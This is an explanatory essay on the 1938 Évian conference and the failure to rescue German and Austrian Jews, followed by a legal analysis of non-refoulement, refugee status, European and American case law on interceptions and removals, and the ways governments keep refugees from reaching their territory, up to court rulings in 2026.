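The first settlers reached Sosúa, on the north coast, in May 1940, when German armies were already overrunning western Europe. About 800 people settled there. Other counts are lower, partly because they measure different things. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum says that the Dominican Republic admitted 645 Jews between 1938 and 1945, which leaves out a last group that arrived in 1947. The Forward, an American Jewish newspaper, says that Sosúa never had more than 500 refugees and that another 200 passed through. By any of these counts, refugees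 filled fewer than one in a hundred of the places offered.

The Dominican government also issued about 5,000 visas to Jews, though far fewer Jews arrived. Some of these visas may have helped people who never went there, since Jews needed proof of a destination to leave Germany.

On the way to Sosúa, refugees might pass through countries that would not let them stay. Marcel Salomon's family sailed there by way of New York in 1941 and spent several days behind barbed wire on Ellis Island. In testimony that the USC Shoah Foundation quotes in *80 years ago*, he remembered his father complaining that Jews were being killed and "they wouldn't let us into America".

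### The Intergovernmental Committee on Refugees

The conference's main result was the Intergovernmental Committee on Refugees, a new body based in London. The delegates defined its task in a resolution of 14 July 1938 (reproduced in Yad Vashem, 1938). Its director would ask governments to provide places for permanent settlement and would negotiate with Germany for "orderly emigration", in which people could take their property. The resolution repeated that everything must happen within existing immigration laws and that governments should not take on any obligation to pay.

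Unlike the 1951 Convention's definition of a refugee, the Committee's mandate also covered people who were still in Germany or Austria but had to emigrate because of their politics, religion or race.

The Committee had little authority and almost no money. The American ambassador reported in a telegram from London that Brazil's representative had pulled out of a meeting on 31 August at the last minute, and that the Brazilian embassy had explained that the country could not assume any part of the responsibility (Kennedy 1938). According to JTA, France told the Committee in December that it was ready to admit 10,000 refugees to its colonies if Britain and the United States did the same.

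George Rublee, the Committee's American director, got Germany to negotiate. Early in 1939 he brought back a plan for organised emigration that went further than he had hoped. But it depended on other countries providing homes, and Germany still would not supply the emigrants with foreign currency. The Philippines offered to take 1,000 refugees a year, and Time magazine called this offer and a Dominican announcement the most encouraging news the Committee had heard since its creation. Rublee resigned after presenting the plan. Later that year, according to a communiqué that JTA published, the British government decided to abandon the rule against public funding because private charities could not raise enough. War broke out soon afterwards and ended most of the Committee's work.

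By 1940 American officials had little faith in it. In a memorandum from that year, published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, one official advised against another meeting and expected that the delegates "will make pretty speeches, or in most cases will not speak at all".

### From Évian to the St. Louis

The Nazis were delighted with the conference. The party's newspaper, the *Völkischer Beobachter*, covered it on 13 July under the headline "No One Wants To Have Them". The article, translated in the Jewish Virtual Library's *German Paper Ridicules Evian Conference* (1938), claimed that Britain and France's reluctance to admit people gave smaller states the courage to refuse too. The delegates' speeches largely support this claim, although the newspaper was hostile propaganda. The German government called it "astounding" that countries which criticised its treatment of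 the Jews would not admit them.

Hitler taunted other governments by saying he would put "these criminals" at their disposal, "for all I care, even on luxury ships". The USC Shoah Foundation places the remark before the conference, although writers often quote it as his answer to the conference.

The foundation also writes that the inaction at Évian "seemed to embolden Hitler", and Roscic calls the outcome a signal to Berlin that nobody cared about the Jews. Four months later, in November, the Nazis organised pogroms across Germany and Austria. The conference may have encouraged them, but the timing is weak evidence of this because Nazi violence had been growing since the annexation of Austria.

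American newspapers described the November pogroms in graphic detail, but 71 per cent of Americans polled at the time opposed changing the quotas to let in more Jewish refugees. Unemployment had reached 20 per cent, and antisemitism was common. In 1939 the Senate failed to support the Wagner-Rogers bill, which would have admitted 20,000 refugee children over two years. The British government did let in nearly 10,000 children, most of them without their parents.

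In May 1939 the German liner *St. Louis* left Hamburg for Cuba with more than 900 passengers, nearly all of them Jewish refugees. As the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum recounts, they were seeking temporary refuge, but Cuba turned most of them away and the ship had to return to Europe. The United States would not let them land either, although many were on its waiting list. During the return voyage, Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands agreed to divide the passengers among themselves.

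Four governments had now admitted the passengers whom Cuba and the United States had turned away. When they divided the passengers among themselves, nobody could have known how much each person's survival would depend on the country. Within a year, Germany invaded three of the four. More than 250 of the passengers died in the Holocaust, but almost all of those whom Britain had admitted survived.

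### How many escaped

The number of Jews leaving Germany and Austria rose after Évian. The Holocaust Memorial Museum estimates that more than 60 per cent of German and Austrian Jews managed to flee. Germany had 525,000 Jews in 1933 and Austria had 185,000 in 1938, so this amounts to more than 425,000 people.

Estimates of the pace of emigration differ. The museum says that about 150,000 had left Germany by 1938, which fits Lernen aus der Geschichte's figure of 130,000 for the end of 1937. Roscic's figure of about 200,000 by the time of the conference looks high beside these, though departures sped up that spring. Bartrop puts the total for Germany alone at just under 300,000 by 1939. On the museum's figures, well over half of those who escaped left in 1938 or later, when other countries were supposedly hardest to enter.

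The United States took more than 100,000 Jewish refugees by 1940, more than any other country. That total must include people who arrived before the conference, because the German and Austrian quota allowed only about 82,000 over three full years. Britain had admitted about 70,000 by the outbreak of war, some only in transit, and roughly 60,000 German Jews had gone to Palestine. The historian Marion Kaplan, quoted in The Forward, estimates that about 100,000 Jews reached Latin America and the Caribbean. These figures cannot be added together, because some people moved twice and not all came from Germany or Austria.

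About 100,000 Jewish refugees left Germany for European countries that it later overran, and many of them died in the Holocaust. If they are part of the museum's 60 per cent, as its account implies, slightly less than half of German and Austrian Jews reached a country that Germany did not overrun. The Nazi government banned Jewish emigration in October 1941, after it had begun deporting German Jews to the east. It killed more than 230,000 German and Austrian Jews.

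### Was it a failed rescue?

Yad Vashem's encyclopaedia entry treats the conference as a rescue that the democracies abandoned. It says that whatever good the conference set out to do ended up "buried in the sand", and that the democracies had made clear they were unwilling to help Europe's Jews.

Bartrop disagrees. He argues that the delegates met to let governments exchange information, not to admit refugees or make any country relax its rules, and that the conference succeeded in this aim. In 1938, he adds, "there was as yet no Holocaust from which Jews needed saving". He does not mean this as a defence, and describes the conference as a joint global effort whose main objective was "to do nothing".

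Bartrop is right about the terms of the invitation, since Roosevelt had ruled out any change in the law before anyone accepted. But Roosevelt had also called for speedy action to avert suffering, and Taylor told the delegates that governments must act effectively. It seems fair to judge the governments by the aim they announced as well as by the limits they set. The delegates knew that the Nazis were robbing and terrorising people who could not leave without a visa, so this judgement does not depend on their foreseeing the death camps. Przystanek Historia warns against judging the conference by the Holocaust, but its own assessment is still largely negative because governments made political gestures and avoided promises.

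Jochen Thies, who wrote a 2017 book on the conference, told Roscic that Britain should have begun by offering 120,000 to 150,000 places across its empire. Thies thought Roosevelt could then have used the offer to persuade Americans to take about 200,000, and some South American states might have followed. In 1979 the American vice-president, Walter Mondale, said that the countries at Évian could have saved every Jew in the Reich if each had taken 17,000 at once.

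Mondale's arithmetic works, since thirty-two countries taking 17,000 people each would have admitted 544,000 of the roughly 560,000 Jews living in Germany and Austria after the annexation. But equal shares would have required Honduras to take as many people as the United States. Thies's proposal is more realistic about which countries could take which refugees. His 320,000 or more places would have made room for nearly everyone who was left behind if they had been added to the places that governments eventually provided. The gain would have been much smaller if they had mostly replaced those places.

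By 1938 a lack of visas was holding many people back, as the 300,000 people on American waiting lists show. More open borders would probably have saved fewer people in 1933 than in 1938, because most German Jews still wanted to stay in 1933. A place in Amsterdam also offered far less safety than one in New York. Even a complete success at Évian would have dealt only with refugees from Germany and Austria. Most of the roughly six million Jews whom the Nazis and their allies murdered lived in countries that Germany had not yet attacked, and the conference had no plan for them.

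### Many possible refuges and no guaranteed one

Several hundred thousand people escaped because there were other states to escape to, and their policies differed. Someone Canada rejected might get into Britain or Bolivia. Shanghai had no passport controls, but people could show a visa for it to the German authorities in order to leave, and Ho Feng Shan, the Chinese consul-general in Vienna, issued thousands of them. If a single government had controlled every border, one refusal would have been enough to stop them all.

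But none of these governments had to admit any particular person, so the differences among them saved some people and left others with nowhere to go. The Holocaust Memorial Museum describes how a girl named Hessy fled with her family from Germany to Paris and then, after France fell, to the unoccupied south. They received an American visa in 1941, but it expired before they could leave, and they could not get it extended. The next year Cuba, which had turned away the *St. Louis*, gave them visas, and they survived. Ludwig and Alice Klein's son had emigrated to the United States in 1937, but they could not get out. In 1940 the Germans deported them to France, where they were held in the Gurs internment camp, also in the unoccupied south. In August 1942 they were sent to Auschwitz.

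## Non-refoulement, the duty not to send a refugee back

Few governments in 1938 had promised not to send refugees back to Germany. Every state that has since joined the 1951 Convention or the 1967 Protocol has promised, under Article 33 of the Convention, not to return refugees to danger. The promise covers only refugees, so whom it protects depends first on the definition of a refugee in Article 1A(2).

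### The definition, phrase by phrase

A refugee must have a "well-founded fear of being persecuted". UNHCR's *Handbook on Procedures and Criteria for Determining Refugee Status* (1979), written at governments' request, treats this as a state of mind plus facts that justify it. An official must decide whether to believe the applicant, and then compare her account with conditions in her country. She need not have suffered anything yet, and what happened to her relatives may be evidence enough. A valid passport does not defeat her claim, since many people leave legally before the authorities learn their opinions. When a whole population flees at once, governments sometimes presume that everyone in it is a refugee.

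Persecution has no agreed definition. UNHCR infers from Article 33 that a threat to life or freedom always counts as persecution if it is for one of the reasons the Convention lists. Other serious human rights violations count too. Discrimination can be severe enough to count, for example when a government destroys a group's livelihood by withdrawing its right to trade, as Germany did to its Jews. Private people can also be persecutors if the authorities knowingly tolerate them or cannot offer effective protection.

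The persecution must be for one of the Convention's five reasons. One of these, nationality, includes ethnic and linguistic groups. Another, political opinion, can count even if the applicant has never voiced it, because the authorities may attribute it to her or she may be likely to express it eventually. People fleeing a famine or an earthquake do not qualify on that basis alone. The African refugee treaty of 1969 is wider than the Convention and also covers people fleeing invasion, occupation or serious public disorder.

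She must also be "outside the country of his nationality". UNHCR allows no exceptions, reasoning that international protection cannot begin while a person is within her own government's jurisdiction. She need not have been in danger when she left. A student abroad can become a refugee if a coup at home makes it dangerous to return. Finally, she must be unable, or because of her fear unwilling, to use "the protection of that country". Some governments read this last condition as excluding people who could have lived safely in another part of their own country.

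In UNHCR's view, a person who meets these tests is a refugee even before any official recognizes them as one. A government that turns people away without examining their claims may therefore be turning away refugees.

### Prosecution and persecution

Governments that persecute people often do it through the courts, so other governments must decide whether someone is fleeing persecution or an ordinary trial. The UNHCR handbook's starting point is that a refugee is a victim "of injustice, not a fugitive from justice", so a burglar who flees a normal sentence for burglary is not a refugee.

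The handbook lists several ways in which a prosecution can amount to persecution. The law itself may punish something it should not, such as giving a child illegal religious instruction. More often the law is acceptable but the authorities apply it selectively, for instance by charging someone with a public order offence because of what her pamphlets say. The punishment may also be excessive. A burglar who is also a dissident with good reason to fear persecution is a refugee unless his crime is serious enough to exclude him.

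Under UNHCR's approach, a political motive for an offence does not by itself make the offender a refugee. If Haya de la Torre had reached Colombia, and Peru had wanted only to try him for rebellion under its general law and give him the usual sentence, fear of that trial would not have made him a refugee. He would have been one if the charge had been a pretext for punishing his opinions, or if he had faced arbitrary punishment.

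Some states punish people for leaving without permission. If the penalty is severe and the person left for one of the Convention's reasons, the penalty itself can justify recognising her as a refugee.

This requires officials in one country to judge the laws and courts of another. UNHCR accepts that they will often have to use their own country's legislation as a standard, but recommends human rights treaties as a better one. The government that brought the charge controls neither standard, which helps the applicant. It also means that officials in two countries can reach different decisions about the same person.

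### What Article 33 forbids

Under Article 33(1), a state may not "expel or return" a refugee "in any manner whatsoever" to the frontiers of territories where her life or freedom would be in danger for one of the five reasons. The rule takes its name from the French word *refouler*, meaning to drive back, which appears in brackets after "return".

The drafters assumed a world of several states, and their wording would make little sense in a world without them. A person can be "outside the country of his nationality" only if there is somewhere outside it. A refugee has lost "the protection of that country", and the treaty exists so that another country can provide a substitute. A state can "expel or return" someone only from a place it controls to a place beyond it, across the "frontiers of territories". Article 31 also requires a host that has not regularised a refugee's stay to allow her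 a reasonable period to obtain "admission into another country".

No article of the UK Government's *Convention relating to the Status of Refugees* (1954) requires states to grant asylum, and the preamble acknowledges that doing so may place "unduly heavy burdens on certain countries". But at a border the duty in Article 33 can have much the same effect as a right to enter. When a woman at a checkpoint says she will be killed if she goes back, the officers cannot tell whether she is a refugee without examining her claim, and she has to be somewhere safe until they finish. UNHCR's *Advisory Opinion on the Extraterritorial Application of Non-Refoulement Obligations* therefore concludes that states will generally have to give people seeking protection access to their territory and to a fair asylum procedure.

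Non-refoulement gives an asylum seeker less than a right of entry would, because the government may still admit her only temporarily or send her to another safe country. If officials reject her claim after a fair hearing, Article 33 no longer stops them from sending her home.

Article 33 forbids returning a refugee to her persecutors "in any manner whatsoever". Without those words, a government could put her on a bus to a neighbouring country, knowing that the neighbour would drive her home the next day, and claim that it had never returned her. UNHCR reads the article as also forbidding removal to any place from which she risks being sent on to danger, which lawyers call indirect or chain refoulement. The neighbour's own breach does not excuse the first government, because the first government helped return her to her persecutors and could have foreseen that result.

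The word "territories" supports this reading, since Article 33 does not name the refugee's own country. It equally forbids sending her to a third country where she would face persecution.

### Exclusions, the security exception and illegal entry

Article 1F denies refugee status to some people who would otherwise meet the definition. It applies, even without a conviction, where there are serious reasons for considering that someone has committed a war crime, a crime against peace or a crime against humanity; has committed a serious non-political crime outside the country of refuge before being admitted there; or is guilty of acts contrary to the purposes and principles of the United Nations.

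Under Article 33(2), people whom the host country regards as dangerous remain refugees but lose the protection against return. This applies if there are reasonable grounds for regarding a refugee as a danger to the host country's security, or if a court has convicted her by final judgment of a particularly serious crime and she is a danger to the community. UNHCR insists that officials must decide each case individually, so a government may not declare a whole nationality dangerous.

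A man who shot a bank guard in his own country and then fled would probably be excluded from refugee status under Article 1F. If he shot the guard in the country that took him in, Article 1F's clause on ordinary crimes would not apply, because it covers only crimes committed before admission. The host country would have to convict him and show that he was still dangerous before it could send him back.

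Refugees often have to break immigration law to reach safety because they may be unable to get a passport or visa. Article 31 forbids states to penalise refugees for illegal entry or presence if they come "directly from a territory where their life or freedom was threatened", report to the authorities without delay and show good cause. Most of the difficulty has been over the word "directly". Under a strict reading, nearly everyone who crosses a second country by land would lose this protection. English judges have interpreted the word more generously, so a refugee who stops briefly on the way keeps her immunity.

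### Torture and the European Convention on Human Rights

Two later bodies of law protect people whom the Refugee Convention leaves out. Article 3 of the Convention against Torture (1984) forbids states to send anyone to a country where there are substantial grounds for believing that they would be in danger of torture. It applies whatever the person has done and whatever the torturers' motive, and it has no security exception. But it covers only torture, which the treaty defines as involving officials in some way. A refugee who would lose her livelihood or spend a few years in an ordinary prison for her opinions cannot rely on it.

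Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights (1950) bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, but does not mention sending people abroad to face it. The European Court of Human Rights applied the ban to extradition in *Soering v. United Kingdom* (1989). British police had arrested Jens Soering, a German, in England, and Virginia wanted to try him for murdering his girlfriend's parents. If convicted, he could expect to spend years on death row. The judges held unanimously that Britain would itself violate Article 3 by handing him over, because it would knowingly be exposing him to inhuman or degrading treatment.

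Soering was a fugitive from justice, whom UNHCR's handbook does not count as a refugee, and the country seeking his extradition was a democracy. The ruling did not prevent his trial. Britain extradited him after receiving assurances that he would not face the death penalty, and a Virginia jury convicted him.

Under *Chahal v. United Kingdom* (1996), a government may not deport someone who faces a real risk of torture, even if it considers him dangerous. The Home Secretary wanted to deport Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh separatist who had lived in Britain since 1971, to India as a threat to national security. Police in Punjab had tortured him on an earlier visit, but India promised that he would be safe. The judges held, by twelve votes to seven, that deporting him would violate Article 3. They doubted that the Indian government could control the Punjab police, and they refused to weigh the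 risk to him against any threat he posed to Britain.

The seven dissenting judges thought that a state may never torture anyone itself, but that removing someone to a risk of torture by others is different enough to allow some balancing. The argument is serious because no government can be certain what another will do, but the majority's rule already accounts for this uncertainty by requiring substantial grounds for believing that the risk is real. How dangerous a person is doesn't help a court judge how likely he is to be tortured. Britain made the balancing argument again in an Italian case in 2008, and the Court unanimously rejected it.

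The European rule has also grown to cover more kinds of harm. According to *The Chișinău Declaration* (Thym, 2026), it now protects people against general dangers such as civil war, whether or not anyone is persecuting them, and in some cases against extreme poverty. Seriously ill people can occasionally rely on it too.

### Whether the duty applies at sea

A government that intercepts refugees before they arrive may argue that it has not returned anyone from its territory. The leading American and European judgments reach opposite conclusions on this argument.

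After a coup in Haiti in 1991, the US Coast Guard picked up more than 34,000 Haitians at sea in six months. At first American officials screened them for possible asylum claims. In May 1992 President George H. W. Bush ordered the Coast Guard to take intercepted Haitians home without screening, and President Clinton kept the policy.

In *Sale v. Haitian Centers Council* (1993), the US Supreme Court upheld the policy of returning Haitians intercepted at sea by eight votes to one. The majority held that neither American immigration law nor Article 33 applied on the high seas. They read "return" as turning someone away at a border, not as carrying them somewhere. They also relied on Article 33(2), the exception for refugees considered a danger to the country "in which" they are. They reasoned that someone on the high seas is not in any country, so if Article 33(1) applied there, a dangerous refugee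 at sea would have more protection than one already living in the United States. They added that some delegates in 1951 had understood the duty narrowly. The majority conceded that the policy might violate the spirit of Article 33, but would not enforce a duty they thought the treaty did not contain.

Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, thought that the ordinary meaning of "return" settled the question, because the Coast Guard took people back to Haiti. He answered the point about Article 33(2) by saying that the exception naturally mentions only people already in a country, since only they can be a danger to it from within. He pointed out that the Haitians were not claiming a right to enter the United States and asked only not to be forced back to Haiti.

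Blackmun's reading fits the text better, because the words "in any manner whatsoever" are hard to reconcile with an exception for ships. The majority's reading of "return" also implies that Article 33 forbids turning refugees away at a land border, which is awkward for governments. In 1997 the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights found that Article 33 had no geographical limit. UNHCR holds that the duty applies wherever a state exercises jurisdiction. Neither view binds American courts, so *Sale* is still the law in the United States.

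*Hirsi Jamaa v. Italy* (2012) arose from similar events. In May 2009 Italian vessels intercepted about 200 people south of Lampedusa. The crews took them aboard military ships, did not tell them where they were going, and handed them over in Tripoli. Eleven Somalis and thirteen Eritreans took Italy to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled for them unanimously. The court found that they were within Italy's jurisdiction because Italy had continuous and exclusive control over them from the moment they boarded. It also found that Italy had violated Article 3 twice, because they risked ill-treatment in Libya and because Libya might send them on to Somalia or Eritrea. Italy had argued that none of them had asked for asylum, but the court held that Italian officials knew enough about Libya that they should have found out what would happen to them there.

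The two judgments do not strictly contradict each other, because they apply different treaties. The American judges were interpreting Article 33, which does not specify where it applies. The European Convention protects everyone within a state's "jurisdiction", and the European judges interpreted this to include people under the state's control as well as people on land it controls. A refugee's protection at sea can therefore depend on which country's coastguard finds her.

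### European governments and Article 3 in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the leaders of nine European countries published an open letter complaining that the European Court of Human Rights' interpretation of the Convention made it harder to deport foreign criminals. The Brussels Times' *Council of Europe adopts declaration one year after De Wever letter* lists the countries as Denmark, Italy, Austria, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. Ministers from the Council of Europe's member states discussed the question at a conference that December, and twenty-seven governments issued their own statement there. A 2026 commentary on Strasbourg Observers, an academic blog, interpreted that statement as an attempt to restrict Article 3 to make expulsion and extradition easier.

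On 15 May 2026 all forty-six member states agreed on a milder text, the Chişinău Declaration, which is reprinted in EIN's *New Council of Europe declaration clarifies ECHR interpretation*. The ministers affirmed that Article 3 is absolute and "contains no exceptions". Having ruled out exceptions, they addressed what counts as ill-treatment. They wrote that the minimum level of severity must remain "high and constant", to avoid unnecessary constraints on expulsion and extradition, and that poor healthcare in the receiving country should prevent a removal only in very exceptional circumstances. They added that diplomatic assurances may remove the risk of a violation.

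The declaration is not binding. Jha (2026) argues in *Soft Words, Hard Borders* that its purpose is to steer how courts interpret the law. Thym points out that it leaves the Court's earlier protective judgments standing, and he thinks it is a mistake to let each government define inhuman treatment for itself. UN experts (2026) objected that the declaration was an attempt to narrow the Convention's protection of migrants. Amnesty International warned in *CoE* (2026) of a "two-tier" system of human rights and complained that the ministers had put political pressure on the Court while three relevant cases were pending.

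The Court decided those cases on 24 November 2026. In 2021 Belarus began encouraging, helping and sometimes forcing migrants to cross into neighbouring countries to destabilise them. Poland, Latvia and Lithuania sent people back to Belarus without examining their requests for protection. Afghans, Iraqi Kurds and Cubans took the three governments to court.

The judges held that Article 3 still applied, but they reduced what governments must check before sending someone back in this situation. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Responding to realities of instrumentalisation of migration at Belarus border* (2026), officials must identify people with evident vulnerabilities, such as children, the sick and the disabled. They must also identify people with a specific basis for claiming that removal would evidently expose them to a real and immediate threat to life or risk of serious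 ill-treatment. People in this second group must normally produce some evidence. Officials do not have to ask whether a person could apply for asylum in Belarus, although they would have to ask this about any other transit country before sending someone there.

The judges unanimously found a violation in the case of one Afghan, whom Poland had removed despite an interim order from the Court. They also found that Latvia had violated the rights of several children and the relatives accompanying them, but not those of other adults. They ruled against the Cubans by eleven votes to six. Lithuania had eventually given the same Cubans refugee status and permanent residence in 2023 (Heri 2026, *On Instrumentalizing Migration*). The Court applies the European Convention, not the Refugee Convention, so its ruling does not settle whether Lithuania broke Article 33. The Cubans' case still shows that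 someone can have a good claim to protection and fail the new test.

The judges' main reason was that a hostile state should not be able to turn the Convention against the countries that honour it. Heri quotes them as adding that treating human beings as instruments is "an affront to the values of the Convention". This is a good reason to punish Belarus, but a much weaker one for giving less protection to the people Belarus exploited. The governments' best reply is that every successful crossing encourages Belarus to send more people. Amnesty International's *Europe* (2026) called the judgments "a devastating blow" to the absolute prohibition of torture. That seems too strong, since states are still forbidden to send back a person who can show an immediate risk of torture. Those who lose protection are mainly people who cannot prove the risk in the few minutes they may have at a fence.

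The Polish case also limited the idea of jurisdiction that had protected the passengers in *Hirsi*. According to *A Passive Trap* (Zaruchas, 2026), the majority held that people still on the Belarusian side were outside Poland's jurisdiction, because it regarded the Polish guards who stopped them from crossing at unauthorised points as merely passive and non-coercive. Four judges dissented. Italy owed a duty to the people its sailors took aboard, but a government that blocks refugees without taking control of them may now owe them no such duty under the European Convention.

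### States that signed nothing

Many refugees live in countries that have joined neither refugee treaty, among them Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Thailand. A general duty of non-refoulement binds these countries only if it is part of customary international law. A rule becomes custom when states consistently follow it because they believe the law requires it.

UNHCR argues that non-refoulement meets both tests. The countries just mentioned have sheltered very large numbers of refugees without any treaty obligation. When the agency protests about a return, governments usually explain or justify what they did. A government that answers "these people are economic migrants" does not deny that returning refugees would be wrong. The International Court of Justice accepted similar reasoning in a 1986 case about the use of force, holding that a state confirms a rule when it excuses its conduct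 by appealing to an exception. UNHCR also cites the joint declaration of 2001, which the UN General Assembly later endorsed, and a New Zealand appeal court that took the same view in 2004.

Critics, notably the legal scholar James Hathaway, reply that practice is nowhere near consistent enough. Tanzania closed its border to refugees from Burundi in 1995, and Macedonia did the same to people fleeing Kosovo in 1999, though both had joined the Convention. A government can easily make an excuse or vote for a resolution. It may also shelter refugees out of sympathy, or because it cannot guard its border, without believing that it has a legal duty to do so. The 2001 declaration has a further weakness as evidence, because the states that made it had already accepted the duty by treaty, and the beliefs that matter most are those of the states that had not.

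The evidence that non-refoulement is customary law is strongest where a government sends an identified refugee back to persecution, since hardly any government openly claims a right to do that. It is weaker where large numbers of people arrive at once and a state shuts its border. Even if the rule is customary law, a state that persistently objected while the rule was forming could claim to be exempt.

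The ban on torture is a peremptory norm, meaning that it overrides any treaty or objection, so no state can opt out of it. UNHCR regards the ban on returning people to torture as an inherent part of this norm. If that is right, even a country that has signed no treaty is forbidden to send a prisoner to torturers, whatever the status of the wider rule against returning refugees.

### A journalist and three states

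Suppose a journalist in state A reports that the interior minister takes bribes. Prosecutors charge the journalist with endangering public order, and she learns that the police torture people held on such charges. States A, B and C have all joined the Refugee Convention, the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the Convention against Torture. C has also joined the European Convention on Human Rights.

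While she is still in A, she is not a refugee. A must not torture her, and must let her leave unless it has a lawful and proportionate reason to stop her. A will say that the pending trial is such a reason. B and C owe her nothing yet, so neither has to give her a visa.

She reaches B's border post and says she is afraid to go back. B may question her and need not promise to let her stay, but it must not push her back into A without examining her claim. If she slips across at night instead, B must not punish her for it, as long as she reports to the authorities promptly and explains why she did it. A still has duties towards her as its citizen, and would have to let her in if she chose to return.

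A now asks B to extradite her. Article 33 covers extradition as well as deportation, so B has to decide whether the charge is persecution. B should look at the wording of the law, whether A uses it mainly against critics, and the likely sentence. If B believes the police would torture her, it must not surrender her, even if the charge is genuine.

B has handed other journalists back to A, so she leaves for C. B must let her go, subject to the same limits that applied to A. C may not send her to A, or to B if B would probably pass her on to A. If C sends her to B anyway and B returns her to A, both states have broken the law, B by returning her directly and C by returning her indirectly. C would also breach its duty by sending her to B if A's agents were likely to kill her there and the police could not protect her. If B had been safe and willing to hear her claim, international law might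 have allowed C to send her back there. C might also try to fine her for entering illegally, on the ground that she did not come "directly" from A. Whether it could do so would depend on how its courts read that word.

C's security service then reports that she is a danger to the country. If there are reasonable grounds for believing this, the Refugee Convention allows C to return her under Article 33(2). The Convention against Torture and *Chahal* still forbid it, because the police in A would torture her. If she faced only two years in a decent prison for what she wrote, those rules might not protect her.

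If she had travelled from B by boat, whether she was within C's jurisdiction would have depended largely on what C's coastguard did. If the crew had taken her aboard, she would have been within it, as the passengers in *Hirsi* were within Italy's. If they had only blocked her way until she turned back, C could have cited the Polish judgment to argue that she was never within its jurisdiction.

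## How governments keep refugees from reaching their territory

Suppose the government of C had wanted to avoid any responsibility for the journalist. The easiest time to act was before she reached its territory, when it had almost no obligations to her. A government that wants fewer refugees without breaking the Convention therefore has a strong reason to prevent them from arriving. James Hathaway calls policies that do this *non-entrée*.

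### Visas and airline fines

A state may require visas from whomever it likes, and hardly any state issues visas for claiming asylum. Someone who admits that she plans to stay will usually not qualify for a tourist visa. Governments make transport companies enforce visa rules. Since 2001, EU law has required member states to fine airlines thousands of euros for each passenger they bring without the right papers. A check-in clerk cannot judge an asylum claim, and the airline risks a fine only if it lets the passenger board. This is why a refugee may pay a smuggler several times the price of a plane ticket.

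Courts have mostly accepted the legal argument for visa requirements, that a state has no duties under refugee law to people who have not reached it. A Syrian couple from Aleppo went to the Belgian embassy in Beirut and asked for visas so that they and their children could claim asylum in Belgium. In 2020 the European Court of Human Rights held that applying for a visa had not brought them within Belgium's jurisdiction.

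Britain went further and posted immigration officers at Prague airport, where they stopped Czech Roma from boarding flights to London. In 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that this did not breach the Refugee Convention, because the Roma had not left their own country. (The judges did find unlawful racial discrimination, since the officers treated Roma passengers far more suspiciously than others.)

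Canada's experience with Mexican asylum seekers suggests how much a visa rule can affect the number of claims. Canada dropped its visa requirement for Mexicans in 2016, and their asylum claims rose from a few hundred that year to about 24,000 in 2023. The government restored the requirement for most Mexicans in February 2024, pointing out that about 60 per cent of the claims had been rejected, withdrawn or abandoned. The complaint is fair as far as those claims go, but a visa rule stops people before anyone has heard their claims, so it also keeps out people whose claims would have succeeded, and nobody can count them.

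### Boats and payments to transit states

A state whose navy takes refugees aboard may become responsible for them, as Italy did in *Hirsi*, though American courts take the opposite view under *Sale*. Italy got around this responsibility in 2017 by agreeing to equip and train the Libyan coastguard, so that Libyan crews would carry out the interceptions. Survivors of one interception that year complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which dismissed their case in 2025. It found that Italy had no effective control over the waters or the Libyan crew, even though Italy's rescue centre had helped to coordinate the response.

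Sea arrivals in Italy fell from about 119,000 in 2017 to about 23,000 in 2018. Fewer people drowned because fewer set out, but UNHCR calculated that one person died on the central Mediterranean route for every 14 who arrived in 2018, compared with one for every 38 the year before. The comparison somewhat overstates the added danger because it leaves out the many people the Libyans caught and took back alive. The figures also omit anyone who later died in a Libyan detention centre or in the Sahara.

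The largest such bargain was between the EU and Türkiye. In March 2016 Türkiye agreed to take back people who crossed irregularly to the Greek islands, and the EU promised up to €6 billion for refugees in Türkiye. The EU also agreed to resettle one Syrian from Türkiye for every Syrian returned there. About 857,000 people reached Greece by sea in 2015, and about 30,000 in 2017. The agreement probably caused much of this drop, but not all of it. Monthly arrivals had been falling since October 2015, and the countries north of Greece had closed their borders days before the two sides signed.

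Türkiye is one of the few states that still limit the Refugee Convention to events in Europe, so Syrians there get a temporary status under national law instead of refugee status under the Convention. Paying a neighbour to stop refugees also gives it leverage. In February 2020 Türkiye announced that it would no longer stop people from leaving for Europe, and thousands went to the Greek land border.

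### Stopping people at the line

In November 2016, when more people were arriving at American border posts than officials could process, the Obama administration began "metering". Officers stood on the American side of the line and let in only as many people each day as the post could handle. The first Trump administration continued the policy, and the Biden administration ended it in 2021 after a court ruled against it.

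The US Supreme Court revived the option on 25 June 2026 in *Mullin v. Al Otro Lado*. American law lets anyone who "arrives in the United States" apply for asylum, and six of the nine justices held that a person standing in Mexico has not arrived. Justice Samuel Alito compared such a person to an American football player who is tackled a yard short of the end zone and does not score. The challengers argued that the law separately mentions people "physically present" in the country, so "arrives in" must cover other people. Alito granted that this argument had "some force", but thought Congress had repeated itself.

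The justices also held that metering did not breach Article 33, because under *Sale* the article does not cover people outside a state's territory. This is hard to reconcile with *Sale*, where the majority had taken "return" to mean turning people away at a border. The two rulings are consistent only if Article 33 protects people who have crossed the border but have not yet been admitted. On that reading, a refugee's treaty rights can depend on whether an officer stops her just before or just after she crosses.

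Alito stressed that metering only delayed people. He expected a prompt legal challenge if a government tried to stop all applicants from reaching the point where they could apply. But the Court's reading of "arrives in" does not depend on how long anyone has to wait, so the challengers would need a different argument. Just Security's *Abandoning Principles* calls the decision a "license to undermine asylum protections at the border". In a statement quoted by News From The States, James Percival, general counsel of the Department of Homeland Security, welcomed it as "an important tool" for securing the border.

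On 20 January 2025, President Trump proclaimed that the situation at the southern US border was an "invasion" and suspended entry for two groups: anyone crossing that border outside an official post, and anyone arriving anywhere in the country without enough medical and criminal-history information. People who entered anyway could not claim asylum, and officials could remove them by a new summary procedure.

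On 24 April 2026, a US federal appeals court ruled in *Refugee and Immigrant Center for Education and Legal Services v. Mullin* (2026) that the president's power to suspend entry does not include a power to remove people already in the country by procedures Congress never enacted. The court left the power to suspend entry itself intact. Congress had given people on American soil a right to apply for asylum wherever they crossed, except those whom the government can send to a safe third country, those who wait more than a year to apply, and those whose earlier claim has failed.

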